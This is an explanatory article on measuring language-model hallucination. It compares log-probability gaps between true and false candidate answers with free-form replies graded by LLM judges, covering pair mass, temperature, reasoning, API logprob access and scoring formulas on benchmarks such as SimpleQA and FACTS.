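# Measuring hallucination in language models: log-probability gaps between candidate answers and free-form answers scored by an LLM judge

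## Two ways to measure whether a model hallucinates

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a wrong birthday or the title of a dissertation that doesn't exist. Researchers measure a model's tendency to hallucinate in two main ways. They can write one true and one false answer to a question and check which one the model assigns the higher probability. Or they can have the model answer the question in its own words and have a second language model grade the reply. Comparing probabilities takes less computation and detects smaller changes, while grading replies is closer to what users see. The two methods do not always agree, so a researcher who measures only probabilities may draw the wrong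 conclusion about the replies.

### What counts as a hallucination

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-source model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. Each answer was specific and plausible, and none expressed any doubt, which separates a hallucination from an admitted guess.

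Researchers disagree about how broadly to define "hallucination". *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 31 frameworks for it and applies the term to every kind of error, including failures of reasoning and social bias. A more common approach distinguishes two types. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "factuality hallucination" for text that conflicts with knowledge about the world and "faithfulness hallucination" for text that is unfaithful to the prompt, for instance to a document the user has pasted in.

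*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input, whereas judging factuality requires an outside authority on what is true. In one example, a user supplies a document claiming that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which *HalluLens* counts as a hallucination because the answer is true but contradicts the document. In another case, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. *HalluLens* counts this only as a factuality problem, because the answer is false but consistent with the training data.

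Their distinction is coherent but hard to apply to short factual questions, because an evaluator can rarely search a model's training data. Work that compares probabilities with graded replies mostly uses such questions, with no document attached. In that setting, "hallucination" means factual error, whether or not the error has a source in the training data.

A model can also avoid the error by declining to answer, which researchers call abstention. This avoids misleading anyone, though it doesn't show that the model knows anything. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, has annotators label replies such as "I don't know" as free of hallucination, and fabricated answers given with high confidence as hallucinations.

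### From probabilities to sentences

Language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and this set of probabilities is the next-token distribution. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example in which the model reads "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. If "all" comes next, the model computes a new distribution, in which "the" has a probability of 0.77. The probability of the continuation "all the" is therefore 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

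Products of this kind shrink quickly as the text gets longer, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves. The natural logarithm of 0.44 is −0.82 and that of 0.77 is −0.26, so the log-probability of "all the" is −1.08. A log-probability of zero would mean certainty, and lower values mean the text is less likely. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the rule for a sequence of any length, which is that its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the earlier tokens.

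To turn a model's probability distribution over the next token into a reply, a procedure called decoding repeatedly chooses a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token. It is deterministic, so the same prompt should give the same reply. But, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, greedy decoding maximises the probability of the next token, not of the whole sequence. A reply that starts with the most probable token can therefore be less probable overall than one that starts with the second most probable.

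Sampling instead draws a token at random according to the distribution. A setting called temperature adjusts the draw, with low temperatures concentrating it on the most likely tokens and high ones evening out the odds. Some systems also discard all but the *k* most probable tokens before drawing, because even a small chance of an implausible token at each step adds up over a long reply. For example, if implausible tokens held 3% of the probability at every step, a reply of 500 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one, and everything after it would build on it. In real distributions, that share varies from step to step. Because sampling is random, a model with fixed probabilities can answer the same question correctly on one run and falsely on another.

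### One question, measured both ways

Jurafsky and Martin use the question "Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'?" to explain how a model answers, and the same question can illustrate both measurements. The probabilities below are invented, and for simplicity each name counts as one token.

To compare probabilities, an evaluator first picks a candidate pair, which is one true and one false answer to the same question. The true answer here is "Charles Darwin". The false one might be "Alfred Russel Wallace", a plausible wrong answer because Wallace arrived at the idea of natural selection independently. The evaluator then runs the model on the question followed by each answer and reads off the probabilities of the answer's tokens, without having the model write anything. If the model assigns 0.80 to "Charles" and then 0.95 to "Darwin", the full name has a probability of 0.76. If the Wallace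 answer has a probability of 0.018, the two log-probabilities are −0.27 and −4.02. Their difference, the log-probability gap, is about +3.7. Since the gap is positive, the evaluator records that the model assigns the true answer a higher probability than the false one.

The other measurement uses free-form generation, in which the evaluator gives the model the question without any answer options and the model can write anything. With greedy decoding, the model picks "Charles", appends it, picks "Darwin", and may continue with a sentence about the voyage of the Beagle. Chat models usually include other words around the answer. In an example from Orgad and colleagues, a model asked for the capital of Connecticut writes that it is Hartford, "an iconic city", and only the word "Hartford" determines whether the reply is correct.

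Often an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answer, finds that word and checks it. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) prints the instructions for one. The judge, a small OpenAI model for most of the systems under test, receives the question, the known correct answer and the reply. The instructions tell it to be lenient about formatting and strict about facts, and to return a verdict of correct or incorrect with a confidence value and a brief reason. For the Darwin question it would return "correct", in agreement with the log-probability gap.

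The two measures are much less likely to agree on a fact that the model has barely learned. In the birthday example, a model might put 1% of its probability on the true date, 0.5% on the false date the evaluator chose, and 5% on 1 January, with the rest scattered over the calendar. The true date is twice as probable as the evaluator's date, so the gap is positive and the model passes. Yet greedy decoding produces 1 January, and a sampled date is wrong 99% of the time. Because the gap compares only two answers, it doesn't show what the model will write when hundreds of others are possible.

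Comparing the log-probabilities of two candidate answers also can't measure whether a model would abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper by Kalai and colleagues, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of them correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The two models gave almost the same number of correct answers, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong ones. A difference in how often they abstain could produce that result even if both models ranked true and false answers identically.

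Kalai and colleagues show that, under certain conditions, a model whose probabilities poorly separate true statements from false ones must also write falsehoods. They turn the model into a classifier by calling a statement valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability, and they test the classifier on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that the error rate of the model's own output is at least about twice the classifier's, as long as wrong answers vastly outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities are roughly calibrated, meaning that they match real frequencies in a weak sense.

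The proof does not establish the converse. A model whose probabilities separate the two well may still write falsehoods, because a better classifier lowers the minimum number of errors but not necessarily the actual number. The classifier is also tested on errors drawn from the whole range of plausible ones, which is harder than a test on a single false answer that an evaluator picked. The calibration assumption suits models that have just finished pretraining, the initial phase of learning to predict text. In a later version of the argument, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect models further trained against hallucination to be poorly calibrated.

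Orgad and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activations of four open models and found cases where a classifier could pick out the correct answer although the model kept generating a wrong one. This makes it plausible that a model can have usable information about the truth that never appears in its replies. The evidence about the log-probability gap is indirect, because the classifiers read activations and not the probabilities of candidate answers.

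### Why researchers use each measure

Log-probabilities are popular despite these differences, largely because they take less compute. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) explains that scoring a fixed answer takes one forward pass (a single run of the model over a piece of text) however long the answer is, whereas generating an answer takes one pass per token. Scoring a pair of candidates therefore takes two passes, while generating a 200-token reply takes 200, not counting the judge's own passes. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes how one pass over the question is enough if both candidates are single tokens, because the distribution at the end of the question already contains both probabilities. The difference adds up for a researcher who wants to test thousands of facts on every version of a model saved during training.

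Log-probabilities also have no sampling noise, because computing them involves no random draw. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025), a study of social bias in models, describes evaluation by generation as prone to noise and heavily dependent on the exact prompt, and repeats its test with log-likelihoods as a check. Log-probabilities still depend on the prompt, though, because rewording a question changes them too.

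The gap is continuous, which is perhaps its greatest advantage for research that alters a model. Suppose an intervention lowers the probability of "Charles" from 0.80 to 0.60. The greedy reply is still "Charles Darwin" and the judge's verdict does not change, but the gap shrinks by about 0.29 if nothing else changes. An experimenter can therefore detect a small effect long before it changes an answer, and can average it over far fewer questions. However, an effect that changes no answers may not matter to people who use the model.

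Log-probability scoring also lets the evaluator choose exactly which facts to test and use the same true and false strings for every model. It doesn't need a judge, which could make mistakes of its own. It also works on models that cannot yet hold a conversation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that log-likelihood scoring is more common for models in pretraining, which lack the question-and-answer format, while matching generated answers is standard for models after further training.

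Access to a model's probabilities can determine which method an evaluator uses. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) tests models on mathematics questions with three options each. It ranks the options by log-likelihood for models with public weights, but has to rely on generated text for closed models because the companies do not expose the necessary probabilities. The scores for the two groups therefore come from different measurements.

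Free-form answers are closer to how people use language models. A user types a question and reads the reply, without giving the model a choice between Darwin and Wallace. Orgad and colleagues allow unrestricted answers for this reason, although they decode greedily and many deployed systems sample. A free-form reply can also contain falsehoods that no evaluator thought of. In *UHGEval*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2023) object to benchmarks built from deliberately false text, produced for example by instructing a model to misunderstand a question, because it is hard to know whether models would make the same errors on their own. They had five Chinese models continue news articles without further instructions, and kept 5,141 continuations with confirmed hallucinations out of 17,714 candidates. Their objection also applies to the false answer in a candidate pair. If no model would ever answer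 the Darwin question with "Alfred Russel Wallace", a wide gap between the two names is weak evidence about the model's actual mistakes.

Free-form scoring is more realistic but harder to do well. Scores depend on the decoding settings and on the judge, and a reply may contain several vague claims, which Kalai and colleagues give as one reason hallucination is hard to define and measure. A researcher with a new training method, or a way of altering a model's internal activations, may therefore understandably use the log-probability gap and report that the method made the model more truthful. But that is a claim about the model's replies, and the researcher has measured only the relative probability of two fixed strings. When does a change in the log-probability gap justify a claim about how often the model will state falsehoods in free-form replies?

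## How the log-probability gap is calculated and what it leaves out

For a question with one true and one false candidate answer, the log-probability gap D is

D = log p(true) − log p(false)

where p(true) and p(false) are the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers after reading the question. Subtracting logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a ratio, so D expresses the odds between the two answers: p(true) / p(false) = e^D, with e ≈ 2.718. At D = 0 the answers are equally probable, at D = 0.69 the true one is twice as probable, and the gap of 3.7 in the Darwin example makes it about 40 times as probable.

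Over a whole set of questions, researchers report either the average gap or the pairwise accuracy, which is the share of questions with a positive gap. These can move in opposite directions. If the gap falls by 1 on nine questions and rises by 10 on the tenth, the average rises by 0.1, but pairwise accuracy falls if two or more of the nine gaps go from positive to negative.

### Why the other tokens cancel out

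A model computes its probabilities in two steps. For every token in its vocabulary it first computes a raw score called a logit. It then raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. With z(v) for the logit of a token v and Z for the total,

log p(v) = z(v) − log Z

If the true and false answers are single tokens competing for the same position, Z is the same for both and drops out of the subtraction:

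D = z(true) − z(false)

This makes the gap convenient for experiments on a model's internals, because the researcher needs only two logits. The other tokens affect the candidates' probabilities only through Z, which cancels in D. If a change to the model raises the logit of a third answer and leaves the two candidates' logits unchanged, Z grows and both candidates lose probability in the same proportion, so D stays the same.

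For longer answers, Z cancels only where the preceding text is identical. Suppose the true answer is Adam Smith and the false one is Adam Levine, an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026). Both start with "Adam", so that token drops out, and D compares "Smith" with "Levine" given that the reply has already started with "Adam". The gap can therefore be large and positive even if the model would almost never start its reply with "Adam".

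### Scoring answers of several tokens

Evaluators usually score a longer answer by summing its tokens' log-probabilities, as in the Darwin example. They supply the text preceding each token, a method called teacher forcing, so the model's own errors cannot accumulate.

The sum of a candidate answer's token log-probabilities is the log-probability that a reply sampled from the model's unmodified distribution begins with exactly that string. The score for "George Washington" therefore also counts replies that begin with "George Washington Carver", the name of an agricultural scientist. An evaluator can exclude those replies by also scoring an end-of-reply marker after each candidate, but this excludes correct replies that continue with another sentence.

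Summing penalises long answers, because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. It also penalises unusual wording. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 score completions of "The bar closed because". "It was 3 AM" had a log-probability of about −16 and "it was 3:30AM" about −20. The explanations are equally good, but swapping one for the other would shift the gap by about 4, more than the whole gap in the Darwin example.

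Holtzman and colleagues attribute such differences to surface form competition. A fixed total of probability is split among different wordings of the same answer, so each wording gets less when there are many. One of their multiple-choice questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The correct option is "Whirlpool bath", but much of the probability for that idea goes to "Bathtub", which isn't one of the options.

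One common adjustment divides the summed log-probability by the number of tokens. In the Darwin example, this reduces the gap from 3.7 to 1.2 because the true name has two tokens and the false one has three. Averaging removes the penalty for length but favours long answers whose endings are predictable. Suppose a one-token true answer has a probability of 0.20, while the tokens in a three-token false answer have probabilities of 0.05, 0.99 and 0.99. The model is four times as likely to write the true answer, but the average log-probabilities are −1.61 for the true answer and −1.01 for the false one, so the averaged gap is negative.

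Holtzman and colleagues propose a different adjustment, which subtracts the log-probability that the answer would have without the question:

corrected score = log p(answer after the question) − log p(answer after a neutral text)

The neutral text is a short phrase that suits the task, such as "? the answer is:". An answer gets a high score if it is much more probable after the question than after the neutral text. The corrected gap is therefore the ordinary gap minus the gap between the same two answers after the neutral text.

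Correcting for how probable each answer is after neutral text helps with rare wordings. Asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada", but "U.S. of A." a lower one. Suppose that "Canada" is 100 times as probable as "U.S. of A." after the question and 10,000 times as probable after the neutral text. The ordinary gap is −4.6 and the corrected gap is +4.6. The corrected sign matches what the model has apparently learned about the two countries, but the model is still 100 times as likely to answer "Canada" as "U.S. of A."

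The choice of score can change results a great deal. Holtzman and colleagues applied all three to the same multiple-choice questions, and the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, reached these accuracies:

| Test | Summed | Averaged per token | Corrected for the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
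| ARC Easy (grade-school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |

Across 16 test sets, the corrected score was best or tied for best on 62% to 87% of them, depending on model size. It did worst of the three scores on HellaSwag, where many wrong options are strange in any context. The correction removes that clue by subtracting the probability of the answer on its own. Holtzman and colleagues suspect that the right answers in ARC Easy are often stock phrases, in which case the raw probability helps.

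Their evidence for why the correction works is weaker than their evidence that it works. On a dataset of causes and effects, they swapped the halves of each sentence so that every option had to predict the same string, which removes the competition between wordings. If that competition was making the summed score less accurate, the swap should have improved its accuracy. Across eight models, accuracy changed by −1.6 to +4.0 percentage points, and the two largest models did not gain. The swapped sentences may read less naturally, which could have hidden an improvement.

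An evaluator can also avoid the wording problem by printing both answers in the prompt, labelled A and B, and comparing the logits of the two letters. The answers' length and rare words then have little direct effect. But the model has to recognise the true answer instead of producing it, and the order of the options can matter. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, gave models short texts about drawing a marble from a bag, which stated how many marbles of each colour the bag held. GPT-4o-mini often favoured the colour that came first in the text, and Llama-3.1-8B the one that came second, regardless of the numbers. The options in that study were words, not letters, but a similar bias could affect a lettered list because it also has an order.

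Scoring each question in both orders and averaging the two gaps removes a constant position bias. If the model adds b to whichever option comes first, the gap is D + b with the true answer first and D − b with it second, so the average is D, the gap without the bias. In the alternative, called cloze scoring, the model sees only the question and the evaluator chooses the candidate with the highest likelihood. Experiments comparing cloze scoring with free-form answers separately test its value.

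### Pair mass

The gap gives the ratio between two probabilities, so a second number is necessary to recover the probabilities themselves. A convenient one is the pair mass m, the total probability of the two candidates:

m = p(true) + p(false)

Since p(false) = p(true) × e^(−D), the pair mass equals p(true) × (1 + e^(−D)), and therefore

p(true) = m / (1 + e^(−D))

This holds for the summed score and for single tokens, but not for averaged or corrected scores, because those no longer correspond to the probability of a string.

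An invented example shows what happens when m changes. A researcher alters a model and measures the probabilities of its answers to one question before and after:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True answer | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| False answer chosen by the evaluator | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Another wrong answer | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| Everything else | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Pair mass m | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Log-probability gap D | 0.69 | 1.39 |

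The gap has doubled because the true answer was twice as probable as the chosen false one and is now four times as probable. The chance that a sampled reply gives the true answer has fallen from 20% to 4%, but a researcher who looked only at D would report an improvement. The lost probability has moved to a wrong answer that the evaluator never scored, and greedy decoding would produce that answer both before and after the change. If the change were reversed, the true answer would become five times as likely and the gap would halve.

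Once D is positive, increasing it further cannot double the probability of the true answer if the pair mass stays fixed. The true answer's share of the pair mass is 1 / (1 + e^(−D)), which is above one half when D is positive and can never exceed one. In the example, this share rose from two thirds to four fifths, which multiplied the true answer's probability by 1.2, but the smaller pair mass divided it by 6.

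If m stays constant, D and p(true) always move in the same direction. When the model reliably answers a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no", m is close to one and D contains nearly all the relevant information. In other cases, the evaluator has to check m, which takes no extra computation because both probabilities are already available.

Lovering and colleagues made this check in their marble experiment by adding up the probabilities of the two colours, counting variants such as "red", "Red" and the same words with a leading space. For the base versions of eight open models, which had only been pretrained, the total was between 0.30 and 0.54. For the chat versions, which were further trained to follow instructions, it was between 0.54 and 1.00. Lovering and colleagues consider a total of 0.30 too low for the ratio between the options to be clearly meaningful, but are comfortable interpreting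 the ratio when the total is above roughly 0.75.

The chat versions also received instructions about the task, so training alone may not explain the increase. But comparing a base model's gaps with those of its chat version clearly involves a change in m as well. The marble texts also name both colours, and the pair mass could easily be lower on an open factual question where the prompt names neither candidate.

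### What falls outside the pair

The gap most obviously leaves out other wrong answers, but it also leaves out correct answers that are worded differently. Yeom and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. For the first token of its answer, one model gave a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.115 to "St" and 0.131 to "C", which starts another accepted name. Together with less likely variants, these correct tokens totalled 0.501, compared with 0.312 for the wrong token "Mos".

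The gap between "Saint" and "Mos" is −0.25, while the gap between all the correct variants together and "Mos" is +0.47. The negative gap predicts the error under greedy decoding, which chooses "Mos" because no single correct token has a higher probability. The positive gap fits sampling, which would start the reply with a correct variant about half the time and with "Mos" less than a third of the time.

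To see how often this happens, Yeom and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models of between 0.8 and 72 billion parameters on 3,000 short questions each. For each wrong answer, they added up the probabilities of every first token that could begin a correct one. That total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, depending on the model, and the share was higher for larger models.

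These percentages probably overstate how often a model had the right answer available. In about 80% of the cases, the model wrote a first token that matched a correct answer and then went wrong, as when "Adam" continued with "Levine". This measure counts the probability of "Adam" towards Adam Smith even if nearly all of it belongs to another Adam. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge the problem and separate out the cases in which the first token was already wrong, which made up between 3% and 10% of all wrong answers. A log-probability gap calculated from the first tokens alone has the same weakness, and can be strongly positive when the full name is false.

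Abstention leaves the gap unchanged if it reduces the probability of all other answers by the same proportion. Suppose the altered model in the earlier example had instead learned to say "I don't know" 70% of the time, with all other answers scaled down accordingly. The true answer would fall from 0.20 to 0.06 and the chosen false one from 0.10 to 0.03. D would remain 0.69, even though the rate of false statements would fall by 70%. This is a practical concern because models often assign high probability to generic replies such as "I don't know", as Holtzman and colleagues note.

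The gap also covers only the candidate answers, so it misses errors that come later in a reply. A model can name Darwin correctly and then give the wrong year for the voyage of the Beagle. Such errors become more likely as the reply gets longer, and the model may build on them. Teacher forcing hides this effect because it supplies the earlier text instead of using what the model wrote.

### Sampling temperature

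The formulas so far describe sampling at a temperature of 1, where the model's probabilities apply unchanged. At another temperature T, the decoding procedure divides every logit by T before converting it to a probability. The odds between two single-token answers then become

p(true) / p(false) = e^(D/T)

With D = 0.69, the true answer is twice as probable as the false one at T = 1. At T = 0.5 it is four times as probable, and at T = 2 only 1.4 times.

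Lowering the temperature can widen the gap between the true answer and the chosen false one while making the true answer less likely, because it also favours any third answer that was already ahead. In the "before" column of the earlier example, suppose the remaining 0.25 is split among 25 tokens with 0.01 each. Lowering the temperature T to 0.5 doubles the effective gap to 1.39, but the other wrong answer rises from 0.45 to 0.79 and the true one falls from 0.20 to 0.16. As T approaches zero, the odds of the true answer over the chosen false one grow without limit, while the probability of the true answer goes to zero.

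For answers of several tokens, an evaluator has to apply the temperature to the logits at each position and add up the new log-probabilities. Dividing D by T would instead sharpen the probabilities of whole sequences. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, point out that this generally gives a different result, because temperature acts on one token at a time, with a new normalising total at every step.

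### Models that write something before the answer

Many current models write a reasoning text before they answer. The probability of an answer then depends on every reasoning text r that the model might produce:

p(answer) = sum over all r of p(r) × p(answer after r)

Here p(r) is the probability of that reasoning text given the question. Scoring a candidate answer placed directly after the question measures only what the model would answer without reasoning, which may rarely happen in use.

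The gap can have opposite signs with and without reasoning. For example, a model that answers immediately might assign a probability of 0.20 to the true answer and 0.60 to the false one, for a gap of −1.10. When it reasons first, 90% of its reasoning texts lead to probabilities of 0.95 and 0.01, and the other 10% contain a mistake and lead to 0.001 and 0.99. Averaged over these texts, the true answer has a probability of 0.86 and the false one 0.11, for a gap of +2.07.

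An evaluator can't add up all possible reasoning texts, so they have to sample some, compute both answers' probabilities after each, and average those probabilities before taking the logarithm. In the example, averaging the two separate gaps instead, with weights of 90% and 10%, gives 3.4, which overstates the true answer's advantage. Sampling also brings back the random noise and much of the computation that log-probabilities were supposed to avoid. Once the evaluator has sampled the reasoning, they could just let the model finish its replies and grade them.

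Ordinary chat models can raise a similar problem because they often start with a word unrelated to the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, studied the first tokens of replies to mathematics problems, usually openers such as "First" or "Let". They forced models to start with openers ranging from the most probable to the 20th most probable, then let them complete each solution normally.

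The base version of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, solved 70.0% of a set of grade-school problems when it started with its most probable first token and 55.3% when it started with the 20th most probable. The instruction-tuned version's first-token probabilities were far more concentrated, with 99.5% on one token and less than one in a million on the 20th. But they had no visible connection with whether the solution was correct, since the model solved 96.66% of the problems when it started with the top token and 96.63% when it started with the 20th. Across nine combinations of instruction-tuned models and test sets, accuracy with these two starting tokens never differed by more than 6.3 percentage points.

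This finding is about openers and does not establish that the probabilities of "Darwin" and "Wallace" stop correlating with the truth after instruction tuning. Kim and No also caution that they cannot say which stage of training caused the change. The finding does show that measuring the gap at the wrong position can mislead. If 99.5% of the probability at the start of a reply goes to an opener, two candidate answers scored there have a pair mass of at most 0.005. If the evaluator scores full sentences, a difference between their opening words can easily outweigh the difference between the facts.

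The right position depends on the model and the prompt. Yeom and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models began their answers immediately when asked short factual questions in a suitable format, while base models given the same prompt tended to write filler first. They also found that when a model chose a wrong first token despite putting a probability of at least 0.2 on correct ones, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest. In base models it stayed near 0.30. The comparison is less reliable because of the filler, but it suggests that instruction tuning can make wrong answers more probable as well as right ones.

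### Access to log-probabilities

Anyone with a model's weights can compute the log-probability of any text, but users of a commercial interface get only the numbers the company returns. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Create a model response*, a reference page for developers, includes an option to return log-probabilities for the text the model writes, along with the most probable alternatives at each position. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user posted a working request for 20 alternatives from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model that does not reason before answering.

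An evaluator can calculate D from such a list if both candidates are single tokens and appear among the 20. If one is missing, its probability is at most that of the last token on the list, so the evaluator can only bound D. The list is usually insufficient for longer candidates, because it gives probabilities for continuing the model's own reply, not the candidate.

OpenAI's reasoning models have offered less access to log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user says to expect this error from GPT-5 series models, "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models." The user who started another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, could get log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning turned off, but not when also requiring replies in a fixed data format. These are users' reports about particular versions, and OpenAI may treat later models differently.

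Google no longer returns log-probabilities for its Gemini 3.X models. In July 2025, Dong (2025) announced in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* that they were available for Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform. A year later, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, why Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash did not return them. The reply was that they "are no longer returned for 3.X models" and that this was intended. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reported that they had stopped working for version 2.5 too.

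Developers can call Anthropic's Claude models through OpenAI's software library, but in September 2025 Anthropic's guide to doing so listed the log-probability setting as ignored. According to a July 2026 version, Anthropic silently ignores most unsupported settings, so a request for log-probabilities may produce no error message. Because access to log-probabilities is so limited, findings about the gap come mainly from models with public weights.

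### The gap is not a confidence score

The log-probabilities that OpenAI does return are better suited to confidence scores. Developers compute a confidence score from the probabilities of the model's own answer and use it to predict whether that answer is wrong. The person who started the GPT-5.1/5.2 thread wanted log-probabilities for this purpose. A simple version averages the log-probabilities of the reply's tokens and flags the reply if the average is low.

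A confidence score can warn users of possible hallucinations while a model is in use, because calculating it does not require the true answer. Calculating the log-probability gap does, and a user who knew the true answer would not need a warning. The total that Yeom and colleagues compute over correct first tokens also requires the true answer, and they describe it as a tool for analysis that cannot serve as a detector.

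The two numbers can also mislead in different ways. In the example of the altered model, the most probable answer is wrong both before and after the change. Its probability rises from 0.45 to 0.70, so a confidence score based on that probability would make the error look more trustworthy. The gap also rises, but for an unrelated reason, because that answer is not one of the two being compared.

Zenn and Geiping tested whether a model's more probable replies are more likely to be correct. They sampled replies from open models of up to about 8 billion parameters on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science, medicine, programming and following instructions. Within a benchmark, the more probable replies were often more likely to be correct, especially in mathematics. Among several replies to the same prompt, probability was a poor guide to correctness, though it did better where the model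 already answered most attempts correctly. This second finding may apply to the log-probability gap, which also compares answers to a single prompt. But Zenn and Geiping compared replies that the models had written themselves, often with many steps of working, so the finding may not carry over to two short answers that an evaluator has chosen.

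## How free-form answers are generated, judged and scored

Measuring hallucination in free-form answers takes more steps than comparing two log-probabilities. An evaluator writes a prompt, chooses the decoding settings and collects one or more replies. A judge then grades each reply against a reference answer or evidence from the web, and the evaluator combines the grades into a score. Changing any of these steps can change the score even if the model stays the same.

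### Prompts, settings and samples

In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) asked 13 models 1,000 short questions, such as when the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born. They used the companies' standard settings and gave the models no tools, so the models had to answer from memory. With tools to look things up, performance on the same questions is nearly perfect.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) collected long answers using prompts with an added request for as many specific details as possible, such as names, numbers and dates. A model that follows this request has more opportunities to say something false than one that writes a short summary.

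Evaluators also often choose hard questions. To make SimpleQA Verified from OpenAI's SimpleQA, Haas and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and near-duplicates, including most of the 119 about the founding of Colombian municipalities. Where they had a choice, they kept questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe FACTS Parametric, a test of 2,104 short questions. They kept only questions that five open models had all failed. A model's error rate on such a test does not measure how often its answers to ordinary users are false.

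The evaluator also decides how many replies to collect per question and how many times to grade each one. Obeso and colleagues collected one reply per question. Cheng and colleagues had their judge grade each reply three times and averaged the results, which reduces randomness in the judge's decisions but not in the model's replies.

### Grading a short answer

For short questions, evaluators mostly use answer matching, in which the judge holds a reference answer and decides only whether the reply agrees with it. The judge doesn't need to know when Racim was born. Haas and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge, with a prompt of 1,124 words adapted from the original SimpleQA. The judge has to grade each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Most of the prompt consists of examples, many of them about the names of Barack Obama's children:

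| Reply | Grade |
|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the model is not sure | Correct |
| Malia, Sasha and Susan | Incorrect |
| The model doesn't know the names, but Obama has three children | Incorrect |
| One is Malia, but the model is not sure about the other | Not attempted |
| Either Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Not attempted |

The grade "incorrect" only partly overlaps with hallucination. It includes wrong answers that the model marks as uncertain. If a model writes that one of Obama's children may be called James but that the user should check, the judge must grade the reply as incorrect, although the model did not present the name as fact. The grade also leaves out some hallucinations, because the judge ignores information beyond the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference answer. A reply with the right birthday and an invented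 list of exhibitions would be graded correct.

Haas and colleagues looked for replies that confuse a judge by having the original SimpleQA judge grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then reading the replies whose grades varied most. Many contained approximate numbers, extra details or a claim that the information did not exist. For numbers, they added an acceptable range to the reference answer. For example, the reference answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282, with an acceptable range of 8,199 to 8,365. The original judge rejected a reply of 8,333, but the new one accepts it. Haas and colleagues still required an exact match for 44% of numeric answers, mostly small counts.

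Cheng and colleagues added a fourth grade, "unknown", for cases in which the judge can't tell whether the reply and the reference answer agree. They found that this improved the judge's accuracy.

### From grades to rates

Suppose a model is asked N questions, answers c correctly and w incorrectly, and abstains on a, so that N = c + w + a. The table shows six ways to combine these counts, applied to the results of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-5, on FACTS Parametric. Wrong answers include any that the judge could not settle.

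| Measure | Formula | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rate | c / N | 57% | 56% |
| Hallucination rate over all questions | w / N | 41% | 31% |
| Hallucination rate over attempted questions | w / (c + w) | 42% | 36% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | w / (w + a) | 96% | 70% |
| F1 | 2c / (N + c + w) | 58% | 60% |
| Score with a penalty of one point per error | (c − w) / N | 16% | 25% |

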